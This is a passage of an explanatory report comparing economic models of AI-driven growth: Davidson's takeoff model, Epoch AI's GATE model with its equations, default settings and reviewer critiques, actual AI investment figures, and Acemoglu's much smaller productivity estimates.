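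At Davidson's value of 0.7, doubling the research effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter argued for a value near 0.1, at which doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 7%. The lower value came from Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study of machine-learning research, which gave estimates between 0.02 and 0.13. Kannegieter added that rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work, and that a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad. Lowering the value from 0.7 to 0.1 in the best-guess scenario delays full automation from 2040 to 2045.

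Davidson conceded that Kannegieter might be right, but gave three replies. First, when spending on a field rises, some of the money goes to higher salaries, which looks like a parallel research penalty in the data. Davidson had already allowed for this by choosing growth rates that reflected how fast the number of useful researchers could grow. Second, a field that expands quickly has to hire weaker researchers, whereas copies of an AI are all equally capable. Third, if many researchers working in parallel achieve little, it is better to run a few copies of an AI at speeds people can't match. A severe penalty could therefore make the acceleration at full automation larger.

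The second and third replies are good reasons not to apply a figure measured on human researchers to AI, but they don't show that 0.7 is correct. Most of the delay Kannegieter found could still happen while people do much of the research. Trammell's 2026 theory of parallel research addresses how well such work can be divided.

### The 2023 assumptions against the record

Davidson assumed that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every two and a half years, which now looks much too slow. He chose that figure to be cautious, though he knew of measurements showing a doubling every one to two years. Cunningham and colleagues collected newer estimates, which start at a threefold gain per year for pretraining alone, a doubling in less than eight months.

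Effective compute has grown faster as a result. If a laboratory's hardware grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, a threefold annual software gain is enough to raise its effective compute by about one order of magnitude a year. That is twice the average speed in Davidson's simple calculation, and it would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in four years instead of eight. The comparison is rough because laboratories also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the compute used in the largest training run may grow more slowly than the laboratory's total. Dividing the four years by 2.5 to account for AI's help could count some of that help twice, because the 2026 figures may already include it.

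World output is so far a poor test of how close full automation is. A decade before full automation, output in the median simulation is doubling every 21 years, which is close to normal growth. Five years before, it is doubling every 8.4 years, or growing almost 9% a year. The world economy in 2026 is growing far slower than that, so the model, taken literally, puts full automation more than five years away. But Davidson warned that the model's growth figures were probably too high because it leaves out delays in using AI, so AI capabilities could be well ahead of output.

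Investment has differed most from the model's assumptions. Scott Alexander recalls in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that the surge of investor interest the model described hadn't happened yet when Davidson released it. Davidson assumed that even after this surge began, the world would take about three years to double its spending on AI chips. He based this on the semiconductor industry's recent growth, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Capital spending by the five technology companies in Juniewicz's count has been doubling about every 15 months. That total includes buildings and some equipment unrelated to AI, but the difference is too large for this to explain.

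The model couldn't have predicted the investment surge, because nobody in it decides how much to invest. Davidson called the missing profit incentives "a significant weakness" of the report. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment is a choice that depends on what automation will earn. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thought it better showed how money from automation pays for more chip factories.

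## How does Epoch AI's GATE model connect computing power to economic growth?

In GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), as in the Full Takeoff Model, spending on AI leads to automation, which raises output and leads to more spending on AI. The main difference is that in GATE a hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest, knowing in advance what returns automation will bring.

The simulation starts in 2025, with world output of $110 trillion and 3.6 billion workers, and moves forward a year at a time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. It also divides computing power between training AI and running it. Equations determine everything else, and *GATE* groups them into three modules: AI development, automation and the wider economy.

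### From dollars to effective compute

At the start, a dollar of hardware can perform about 10^18 operations a year. This figure is hardware efficiency, H, and it grows according to a version of the idea equation with money in place of researchers:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (spending on hardware research)^λ

Software efficiency, S, follows the same equation with its own constants. It starts at 1, and a value of 2 means each operation achieves as much as two did in 2025. Epoch AI set θ so that hardware initially improves by 27.5% a year and software by 70%. The software figure is well below the newer estimates of a threefold gain or more.

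For both kinds of research λ is 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Epoch AI started from 0.4, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for people working on the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplied this by 0.35, because part of any extra spending raises prices instead of buying more research.

The GATE paper and Epoch AI's current documentation give different values for φ, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The documentation lists returns to research (λ/φ) of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With a λ of 0.14, φ for software is about 0.11. The paper instead calculates φ as 0.32 by dividing the unadjusted λ of 0.4 by 1.25, which implies returns to software spending of only 0.44. Software progress would therefore slow down much sooner in a model rebuilt from the paper alone.

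GATE also caps progress at 100,000 times the starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. The rate of improvement falls in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude left before the cap, so when software is 100 times better than in 2025, it improves at half the rate the equation would otherwise give. The hardware cap comes from estimates of how little energy a conventional chip could use. The software cap is closer to a guess. Algorithms had improved roughly 10,000-fold since 2014, and Epoch AI thought they would probably improve by that much again.

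The planner can also buy more chips. Effective compute, C, then changes each year as follows:

change in C = (growth rate of S × C) − (0.3 × C) + (new chips at list price × H × S)

H appears only in the last term because better hardware improves only the new chips, while better software improves the whole stock. The middle term removes the 30% of chips that fail or become obsolete each year. If the world bought no chips for a year but kept up its software research, it would lose 30% of its hardware but end the year with about 19% more effective compute (0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19).

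Expanding quickly costs more than the list price, because chip factories and their specialised equipment take years to build. If new chips add a fraction x to the existing stock in a year, the default settings give

cost ÷ list price = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

In GATE, adding 10% to the stock of computing power costs 1.3 times the list price of the added hardware, adding 50% costs 3.75 times the list price, and doubling the stock costs ten times. The markup is much smaller for ordinary capital. Spending a sum equal to the value of the existing stock would add 73% to ordinary capital but only 37% to computing power.

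The penalty for chips looks too steep for recent conditions. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the formula implies that chips should cost more than 20 times their list price, but buyers have paid far less. One reason may be that AI chip makers have been able to take over factory capacity from other kinds of chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

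The last constraint is heat, which makes usable computing power level off at 2 × 10^38 operations a year. That is roughly what the most efficient conventional chips could do with 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates into space. The simulation starts with about 10^28 operations a year, so this limit matters only very late in the run.

### Training a model or running it for longer

Training is a fixed cost, because a developer can copy a trained model any number of times. Running the model costs something every time. But the two are partly interchangeable, since a model that gets more computation while it works can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. GATE represents this with

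capability = training run × (limit on extra running compute)^(1/m)

where m is the slope of the trade-off, meaning the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that make up for one order of magnitude of training.

The paper's example has a training run of 10^30 operations, a limit of 100 times the normal running compute, and a slope of 2. With that slope, 100 times the running compute has the same effect as 10 times the training compute (the square root of 100), so the model can do whatever a model trained with 10^31 operations could do. Only tasks that a 10^30 model can't do with normal running compute need extra, and the hardest of these need the full 100 times. If the planner later trains a model with 10^31 operations, those tasks need only the normal amount. A bigger training run therefore reduces the compute needed to run hard tasks and makes new ones possible.

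The default limit is far higher than the one in the example, allowing 100,000 times the normal running compute, which multiplies capability by about 316. Epoch AI based this on a 2023 review by two of its researchers, who put the possible increase at two to six orders of magnitude depending on the task. Epoch took the midpoint and added one more order of magnitude, because developers often train models for longer than necessary to reduce the compute needed to run them, and could do the reverse. The resulting default of five orders of magnitude is optimistic, since according to the paper most individual techniques shift only one or two, and combinations rarely manage more than a few.

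GATE also treats all training as a single run that never stops, adding each year's training compute to the total. This simplification causes little error while training compute grows exponentially, because the most recent years then account for most of the total.

### From effective compute to digital workers

GATE ranks all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest. At the start, AI can do 10% of them, and this share stays fixed until capability reaches about 10^30.5 operations. Each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5. The ranking includes physical tasks, but the model has no robots, and Epoch AI doesn't specify where any particular task ranks.

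The compute requirement for full automation is probably too high by GATE's own assumptions. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, whose estimates are for 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. The paper doesn't adjust for the years in between. At GATE's rate of 70% a year, five years of software progress would lower the requirement by more than a factor of ten.

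Being able to do a task isn't enough, because somebody also has to run the AI. For each automated task, GATE calculates

digital workers = running compute assigned to the task ÷ running compute needed to match one person

In GATE, a digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year to match one person at the easiest task and 10^24, a billion times as many, at the hardest. Both figures are extremely rough. The lower one is based on early software for reading printed characters, which used about a million operations per character. The upper one is based on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Epoch AI raised that estimate because brains are so efficient.

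GATE can treat displaced workers in one of two extreme ways. By default, they move immediately to the tasks AI can't yet do and spread evenly across them. In the alternative, workers never change tasks, so displaced workers remain in their old tasks in the equations but add almost nothing there alongside the machines. Real workers would retrain, search for jobs and sometimes give up, which falls somewhere between the two cases.

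### From digital workers to output

The third module combines labour with everything else the economy needs:

output = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

The CES formula combines all the tasks done by people and AI into T, the total labour input. K is ordinary capital, F is a factor in fixed supply (such as land), and A is total factor productivity.

With the default values of α = 0.35 and μ = 0, doubling capital alone raises output by 27%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Once AI can do every task, investment can increase both, so investment alone can keep the economy growing.

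When μ is zero, land and natural resources never limit growth. Users can raise μ to as much as 0.3, where doubling both capital and labour raises output by only 62%. Raising μ is the simplest way to test whether something other than labour would become the bottleneck.

The productivity term A stays constant because GATE has no technological progress outside AI hardware and software. In the model, AI never speeds up medicine, materials science or anything else that would raise productivity. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the economic effects too small. It left such progress out partly because, with many settings, growth would become infinite in finite time, and the planner would have no sensible way to compare plans.

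### Why GATE has a planner, and how it finds the best plan

The planner tries to maximise the welfare of a typical household over all future years:

welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, and g is population growth. Population growth gives the future more weight because more people will be alive then. β is impatience, 5% a year by default. η determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. At its default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth a little over a third as much. This discourages investment in AI, because the benefits go to people who will be much better off anyway.

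The default for β looks like a mistake, or at least a very cautious choice. Epoch AI bases it on the 3% to 7% discount rates that governments in developed countries use to compare costs and benefits in different years. Those rates often already account for people getting richer, which GATE accounts for separately through η. The planner therefore probably discounts the future more than the evidence supports, and invests less than it otherwise would.

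Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary guesses about how the markets for chips, AI models and research will work. In standard theory, a planner makes the same choices as perfectly competitive markets with no spillovers, so the result is a useful benchmark. But the model leaves out rival laboratories that race each other or hold products back. It also doesn't calculate wages, prices or interest rates, which makes GATE harder to test. Interest rates, for instance, reflect what investors expect, so a model that predicted them could be tested long before full automation.

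No formula gives the best plan, so a computer searches for it by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. It starts with a guess at every year's decisions, calculates total welfare, changes each decision slightly in whichever direction raises the total, and repeats. The planner makes five choices a year: four shares of output (the fifth share is whatever remains) and the split of computing power between training and running AI. The search covers 160 years, or 800 numbers, but users see only the first 80 years. If the search also ended at year 80, the planner would stop investing as that year approached.

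The search can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would give higher welfare. To catch this, GATE also tries a much cruder plan, with one set of decisions for each phase of automation. If the cruder plan gives higher welfare, the main search has failed to find the best plan. Epoch AI also suggests that users who get a strange result change the settings slightly and check whether the result still appears.

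### Add-ons for spillovers and uncertainty

Investment in GATE is set by a planner who knows everything and benefits from every discovery, and who therefore invests more than real companies would. With the default settings, the model predicted growth so fast that its developers didn't believe it. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they introduced three add-ons to see what might slow growth down. One can prevent displaced workers from changing task, and the other two affect investment.

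The research add-on represents spillovers, the benefits of a discovery that go to competitors and others. It divides research spending by a number, 8 by default, before calculating what the spending achieves. According to the paper, the planner plans with these pessimistic figures, and the simulation then applies the true ones. The documentation describes a harsher version in which research really is less productive. Either way, dividing research spending by 8 reduces the calculated growth of efficiency by only about a quarter, because λ is so low.

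With the uncertainty add-on, the planner no longer knows whether AI can ever do every task. In Epoch AI's example, the planner starts with a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will eventually do everything. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the planner rules out the first possibility. Under the paper's rule, the other two probabilities then rise to 60% and 40%. The documentation gives 55% and 45% because it divides the rejected 50% equally instead of in proportion. AI always reaches the highest level on the list, so the add-on can delay investment but can't produce a world in which AI never reaches full automation, unless the user removes full automation from the list.

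### The default settings

Epoch AI considers the first four settings in this table the most important. The evidence behind them varies a great deal.

| Setting | Default | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | Cotra's comparisons with the human brain and evolution |
| Share of the distance to full automation over which the number of automated tasks rises | 55% | A decade of growth at recent rates would bring the largest training run to 10^30.5, and several studies expected substantial automation by then |
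| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Chip performance per dollar and research spending, 2006 to 2022 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Estimates for several kinds of software, from 0.5 to 3 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | about 0.6 | Published estimates for the whole economy, from 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | Computing's share of world output, and a study of automation from 1987 to 2017 |
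| Time needed to expand chip production | 2 years | Chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, in a sample of 635 |
| Steepness of the penalty for faster expansion | 4 | Judgement; ordinary capital has a value of 2 |
| Chips lost each year | 30% | Processors in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average |
| η | 1.45 | A review of 2,735 estimates, adjusted for rising incomes |

The evidence for the elasticity of substitution is weaker than the table might suggest. The published range measures how easily capital can replace labour, not how easily one task can replace another. Economists have no good measurements of substitution between tasks, even though it largely determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output.

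### One dollar round the loop

If the planner spends a dollar on chips at the start of the simulation, in a year when the stock of chips is growing by half, it pays 3.75 times the list price and gets about 2.7 × 10^17 operations a year. That is enough to run about 34 digital workers on the hardest of the tasks AI can already do. These workers would add almost nothing to output, because the world's existing chips could already supply over a trillion digital workers for those tasks, while only 3.6 billion people are available for all other tasks.

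The dollar is more useful in training, but it earns nothing there at first. With the maximum extra compute for running the AI, the largest training run at the start of 2025 gives a capability of about 1.6 × 10^28 operations. AI can't automate any new tasks until capability reaches 10^30.5 operations, so the largest training run has to grow about 200-fold before the dollar earns anything.

The next tenfold increase takes automation from 10% of tasks to 25%. If digital workers are plentiful by then and displaced people move to other tasks, output rises by about 35%, even with no more ordinary capital. If displaced people can't move, it rises by 20%. In a $110 trillion economy, a 35% increase is worth nearly $40 trillion a year. The planner can spend part of that on more chips and research, which starts the loop again.

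### What GATE adds to the Full Takeoff Model

GATE's planner invests in AI even when the investment won't pay off within the year, because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho put the total earnings of the world's workers at around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Reaching full automation even a year sooner is therefore worth a great deal of money now.

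In GATE, changing the cost of chips, the difficulty of the hardest tasks or the planner's impatience changes how much the planner invests. Users of the Full Takeoff Model instead set the growth rate of investment in advance, and can't use the model to find out whether faster growth would be worth paying for. GATE can therefore be used to estimate things that the older model can't, such as how much a tax on chips would delay automation, or how far doubts about AI's potential would reduce spending on it.

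GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive, which gives the planner a reason to spread investment over several years. Because the planner must give up consumption to pay for chips, the model can show whether a burst of investment would make people better off.

However, GATE leaves out the automation of AI research, one of the interesting features of the Full Takeoff Model. Research in GATE depends only on money, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho point out that for software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, the entire economy in GATE would have to grow by more than 1,000%. GATE therefore can't represent an AI laboratory whose systems rapidly improve their own software while the rest of the economy carries on as usual.

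## How far can GATE's predictions be trusted?

When Epoch AI announced *GATE* in March 2025, it reported three main results. Worldwide investment in computing might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even if research on hardware and software brought only modest returns, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Meanwhile, the economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year.

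The last range runs from 6% to 60% a year. Potlogea and Ho later gave a more precise figure for the default settings, 23% growth in 2027, and called it extremely unlikely to come true. That growth rate is more than ten times what the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add to US output over a decade.

In GATE, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year somewhere between 50% and 70% automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human tasks to slow growth more than this. But when digital workers are plentiful, going from 10% automation to 30% can raise output by about half. That increase amounts to growth of 4% a year if it takes ten years and 23% a year if it takes two, so growth depends heavily on how much the planner invests in speeding up automation.

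### Why the planner spends so much so early

With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI gave this as an example of the model's unrealistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho give a higher figure for 2025, 24% of output or about $25 trillion.

The planner spends this much because full automation would be worth something like the $50 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. Suppose extra spending now would bring full automation forward by a year, from eleven years away to ten. At GATE's 5% discount rate, $50 trillion in ten years' time is worth about $30 trillion today, so the planner could spend $25 trillion to gain that single year and still come out ahead. (This is an overestimate, because it ignores the lower weight the planner gives to people who are richer.)

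Waiting and then catching up would be expensive because of the steep penalty for rapid expansion. The planner also has no reason to wait until AI starts earning money, since it knows full automation is coming and doesn't have to persuade lenders.

Potlogea and Ho used GATE's add-ons to relax some of these assumptions. Cutting the planner's estimate of the returns to research tenfold barely changed first-year investment, probably because most of the money goes on chips. When they also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never get beyond 30% of tasks, first-year investment fell from 24% of world output to around 15%. They then also prevented displaced workers from changing tasks. Growth was still 12% a year by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak, and it still became explosive around full automation.

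GATE's developers concluded that explosive growth is possible in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought. But this result is partly built in, because AI eventually does everything in all their runs. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) tried the web version of GATE and couldn't find settings that avoided a takeoff. When Benzell entered the highest compute requirement the site allowed, 10^41 operations, world growth still reached 10% a year in 2030. If no settings produce ordinary growth, GATE's results are poor evidence that ordinary growth is unlikely.

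### What the world has spent instead

Actual investment in AI in 2025 did not reach $25 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on capital investments in 2026. That is a little under 1% of world output, and not all of it is for AI.

The US figures are also small by GATE's standards. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4% of GDP in early 2026 covers all computing infrastructure, including ordinary office computers. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of about 1.5%, but attributes only about 0.8% of GDP to AI. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so 0.8% of US GDP is about 0.2% of world output, or roughly a hundredth of what GATE's planner would spend. The estimate doesn't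 count data centres that American companies build abroad.

Spending is growing quickly, though. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects capital spending by five American technology companies to double from over $400 billion in 2025 to over $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their operating cash flow for the first time. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the US buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, making it larger relative to the economy than the railway or electrification booms. Even so, the projected eight-year total of $10.3 trillion is less than half of what GATE's planner would have spent in 2025 alone.

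Epoch AI gave no date for its prediction that investment may exceed 10% of world output, so it could still come true. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass 10% of world output in about 2032. The companies would have to borrow a lot of money to spend that much.

The growth prediction looks much worse. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). Benzell and Fradkin had put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise that much on average across the whole economy, which includes people who mine ore by hand.

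These comparisons fairly test whether GATE's planner, with the default settings, describes how the world invests, and it clearly doesn't. They test the rest of the model much less well. GATE predicted 23% growth in 2027 assuming the world would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, so ordinary growth in 2027 won't show whether that much computing power would have had the predicted effect.

To test that part, somebody would have to enter actual spending and check whether GATE then gives a realistic amount of automation and growth. The *GATE* paper suggests that other researchers adjust the settings to match current spending on computing, but this is awkward because the planner chooses the spending. Benzell recalled telling Tamay Besiroglu, about a year before the podcast, that users should be able to set the saving rate themselves, which would have made the test much easier.

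Potlogea and Ho went further and took the gap as at least some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI, though they added that the case for investing more has to be weighed against AI's harms. They suggested several reasons why investors were spending so much less than the planner, including expected regulation, special taxes on AI profits, the cost of robots, and conformism. They also accepted that GATE might be wrong in ways that investors could see, and said they couldn't identify the main cause.

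If a model differs from reality by a factor of 25 or more and its developers can't explain why, the model is more likely to be wrong than the world's investors are. But Potlogea and Ho were right about the direction of investment. In June 2025 they described OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project as puny beside GATE's figures, and cloud companies now spend nearly twice Stargate's budget in a single year.

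### Two reviewers who wanted different models

Epoch AI commissioned a review from the economist Ben Golub, who was enthusiastic. He knew of no earlier economic model that distinguished between hardware and software improvements the way GATE does. He thought a leading economics journal might publish the paper after revisions.

Golub's one real disagreement was with the idea that an economy can accumulate labour. Epoch AI describes digital workers as labour that investment can keep adding to. Golub replied that a digital worker is only a copy of a model running for as long as someone needs it, and that chips and algorithms are the things that accumulate. Accepting this wouldn't change GATE's results, because GATE already calculates the number of digital workers from the stock of computing power. But it would make the model easier to understand for economists, who are used to models in which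 capital and ideas accumulate.

GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for all tasks in all years. Golub suspected that many of its qualitative predictions wouldn't hold if the elasticity changed over time or varied a lot across the economy. Golub cited a 2025 paper by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in which the way people and AI work together changes as AI improves. AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a more capable AI might supervise or replace the same professional. Golub didn't think Epoch AI needed to fix this in the first version of GATE.

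Benzell and Fradkin had a similar complaint. Benzell had no idea how anyone would measure the elasticity of substitution between tasks such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He advised users to choose a low value, because the few tasks that nothing can replace hold back output more than the many that are easy to replace.

Golub accepted the planner as a starting point, but wanted Epoch AI to add taxes and subsidies so that governments could use the model to compare policies. Golub also questioned whether companies invest too little in AI research. They may invest too much if the winner of a race can expect a monopoly, and they don't bear all the risks they create. Slower development might then be better for society.

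Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, spent about three hours on the paper and had more fundamental objections. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman performance. In GATE, more computing power adds digital workers, but none of them is ever smarter than a person.

Greenblatt wanted GATE to show how AI would get better at research as it became more capable, and whether AI could build chip factories faster than people or find a completely different way to make chips. GATE also sets aside no computing power for research experiments, which Greenblatt believed were using more computing power than either training or running models.

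The web version of GATE offers users a set of aggressive values taken from the 95th percentile of published estimates. Greenblatt thought the resulting takeoff was much slower than the most likely one, and suspected that no change to the settings would fix this.

Economists found GATE absurdly fast and Greenblatt found it too slow, but they were mostly objecting to different parts of the simulation. The economists couldn't believe that GDP would surge within two years. But Benzell understood the default run to reach full automation only in 2035 or 2040, and Greenblatt thought AI itself would improve much faster than GATE allowed, whatever happened to GDP.

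The reviewers also wanted different kinds of paper. Golub asked for a much shorter one that began with a very simple model, as Charles Jones's papers often do, and made one point that an economist could explain to a colleague in a brief conversation. Greenblatt wanted forecasts, settings closer to the views of people who expect a fast takeoff, and a clear account of what GATE added to Davidson's model. Greenblatt guessed that the paper was meant for academic economists. Both reviewers asked for more example results in the main text.

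Potlogea and Ho cited the criticism from both sides as a reason to take GATE's results seriously. That doesn't follow, because the critics noticed different omissions and could all be right.

### Which way the omissions push the results

Epoch AI is open about what GATE leaves out. The paper says which way some of the omissions push the results, and the direction of most of the others is fairly clear:

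| What GATE leaves out | Likely effect on its predictions |
|---|---|
| Technological progress outside AI | Growth is too slow |
| Robots and other equipment for physical work | Automation and growth are too fast |
| New tasks for people | Full automation comes too early |
| Shortages of training data | Automation comes too early |
| Laws that reserve some work for people, such as judging | Automation is too fast |
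| Competition between AI companies | Investment could be too high or too low |
| Breakthroughs that give AI new abilities instead of cutting costs | Automation could come too early or too late |

These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different years. Leaving out robots, data and laws matters most at the beginning, when GATE predicts a surge in output before anyone could have built the machines. The lack of technological progress in the model has its largest effect at the end. The paper notes that models of this kind often predict that growth will level off after full automation, whereas discoveries in other fields might keep it accelerating.

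New tasks are harder to assess. Golub gave the example of people taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If such work keeps appearing, AI may take much longer to automate everything, or may never do so. But people do new tasks because the results are valuable, so output might be no lower.

The paper also mentions a physical limit that GATE doesn't include, and which could be more serious than its place in the list of limitations suggests. In 2024, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. GATE's requirement for full automation is 10^36.5, but that figure includes gains from better software and from running models for longer. Even with the largest gains GATE allows from both, full automation needs about 10^30 actual operations of training, which is within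 the range where the limit could apply.

### The missing follow-up

In March 2025 Epoch AI said it would soon publish a technical paper analysing GATE's predictions and how robust they were. Potlogea and Ho's newsletter article in June covered some of this analysis, including the effects of the add-ons, but it is short and mostly gives their general conclusions. As of early October 2026, Epoch AI's economics page did not list the technical paper. The departure of Erdil, who had started the project, and Besiroglu, who had coordinated it, may be part of the reason.

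The original paper's appendix on how the computer finds the best plan still contains two notes between the authors. In one, an author suggests explaining what they did to stop the search from getting stuck. In its online guide to interpreting the results, Epoch AI warns that errors in this search make GATE unreliable for some settings. Epoch AI also says that the predictions are not its own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

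In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an Epoch researcher writes that GATE has more than 40 parameters, a "clunky" solution method, and add-ons that can make it especially unstable. The researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to rebuild GATE's web version from the GATE paper and the existing site. The copy looked convincing but predicted a far smaller increase in world output than the original did.

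The researcher blamed mistakes in the copy. That is probably right, but the paper and the documentation differ on returns to software research, which may have contributed.

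## Why do mainstream productivity estimates come out so much smaller?

GATE's default run had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI will make the US economy less than 1% more productive over a whole decade. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets there with a single multiplication:

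productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the published inputs. AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, and using it will be profitable for 23% of those, so AI takes on 4.6% of all tasks. It saves 27% of the labour cost on each task. Labour makes up 53.5% of the total cost, so each task's total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

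Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is the average saving in two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. He then lowered the estimate to about 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn and the savings on harder tasks will probably be smaller. GDP could rise by up to 0.9%, a little more than productivity, because a more productive economy attracts investment.

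### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If people spend 2% of their money on something and its cost falls by 10%, the economy as a whole becomes 0.2% more productive. If people spend the same amount on electricity and haircuts, the same small percentage fall in the cost of either has the same effect, even though most businesses would stop without electricity and hardly any would stop without haircuts. This is because the price people will pay for a little more electricity already reflects everything they would do with it. The effect of a small change therefore depends only on how much the cost falls and the share of spending.

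The theorem assumes efficient markets, and it is exact only for very small changes. After a large change, people spend differently, so the old shares give the wrong answer.

### The same sum with larger inputs

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. Korinek and colleagues use a closely related formula for the three scenarios in their Anthropic paper. The MIT calculator puts all of these inputs side by side:

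| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

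Aghion and Bunel use the same method as Acemoglu, so the gap between his estimate of 0.66% and their 6.8% comes entirely from the inputs. Each of their inputs is higher than his, but none is more than three times as large. The estimates differ tenfold because the inputs are multiplied together.

Korinek and colleagues find that, with the extreme inputs, US GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year. GDP rises by much more than productivity because automation makes capital more profitable, so people supply more of it. They don't say how likely this scenario is, but it shows that a fairly conventional economic model can produce growth about two-thirds as fast as GATE's 23% if the inputs are large enough.

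The method matters less than the inputs at this scale. For the substantial scenario, Hulten's shortcut gives a gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%. (Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so the percentages in the table multiply to slightly less.)

The shortcut fails when AI makes a large share of tasks almost free. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output quadruples, a gain of 300%, when machines do half of all tasks at no cost and the displaced workers move to the rest. If labour is the only cost, Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 50%, which is half of all spending times a saving of 100%. The shortcut counts the labour saved at the old level of output, but leaves out most of the extra output people can produce once they have half as many tasks to do.

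Acemoglu's formula also limits how large the productivity gain can be. If AI did every task at no cost, the first three inputs would all be 100% and productivity would rise by 53.5%, or 4.4% a year over ten years. The formula therefore can't produce explosive growth under any assumptions about AI, and it was never meant for that case.

### Acemoglu's view in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed, although AI has surprised him. In April 2026, he said that widespread automation would not come in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Digital Today reported in May that his view had changed little in two years. In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave his estimate as roughly 0.55% over the decade.

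In July Acemoglu acknowledged that AI had improved surprisingly fast around the turn of the year, especially at coding and simple cognitive tasks. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reports that he also signed *We Must Act Now* that month, a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, but still doubted that AI would advance as quickly as its promoters claim.

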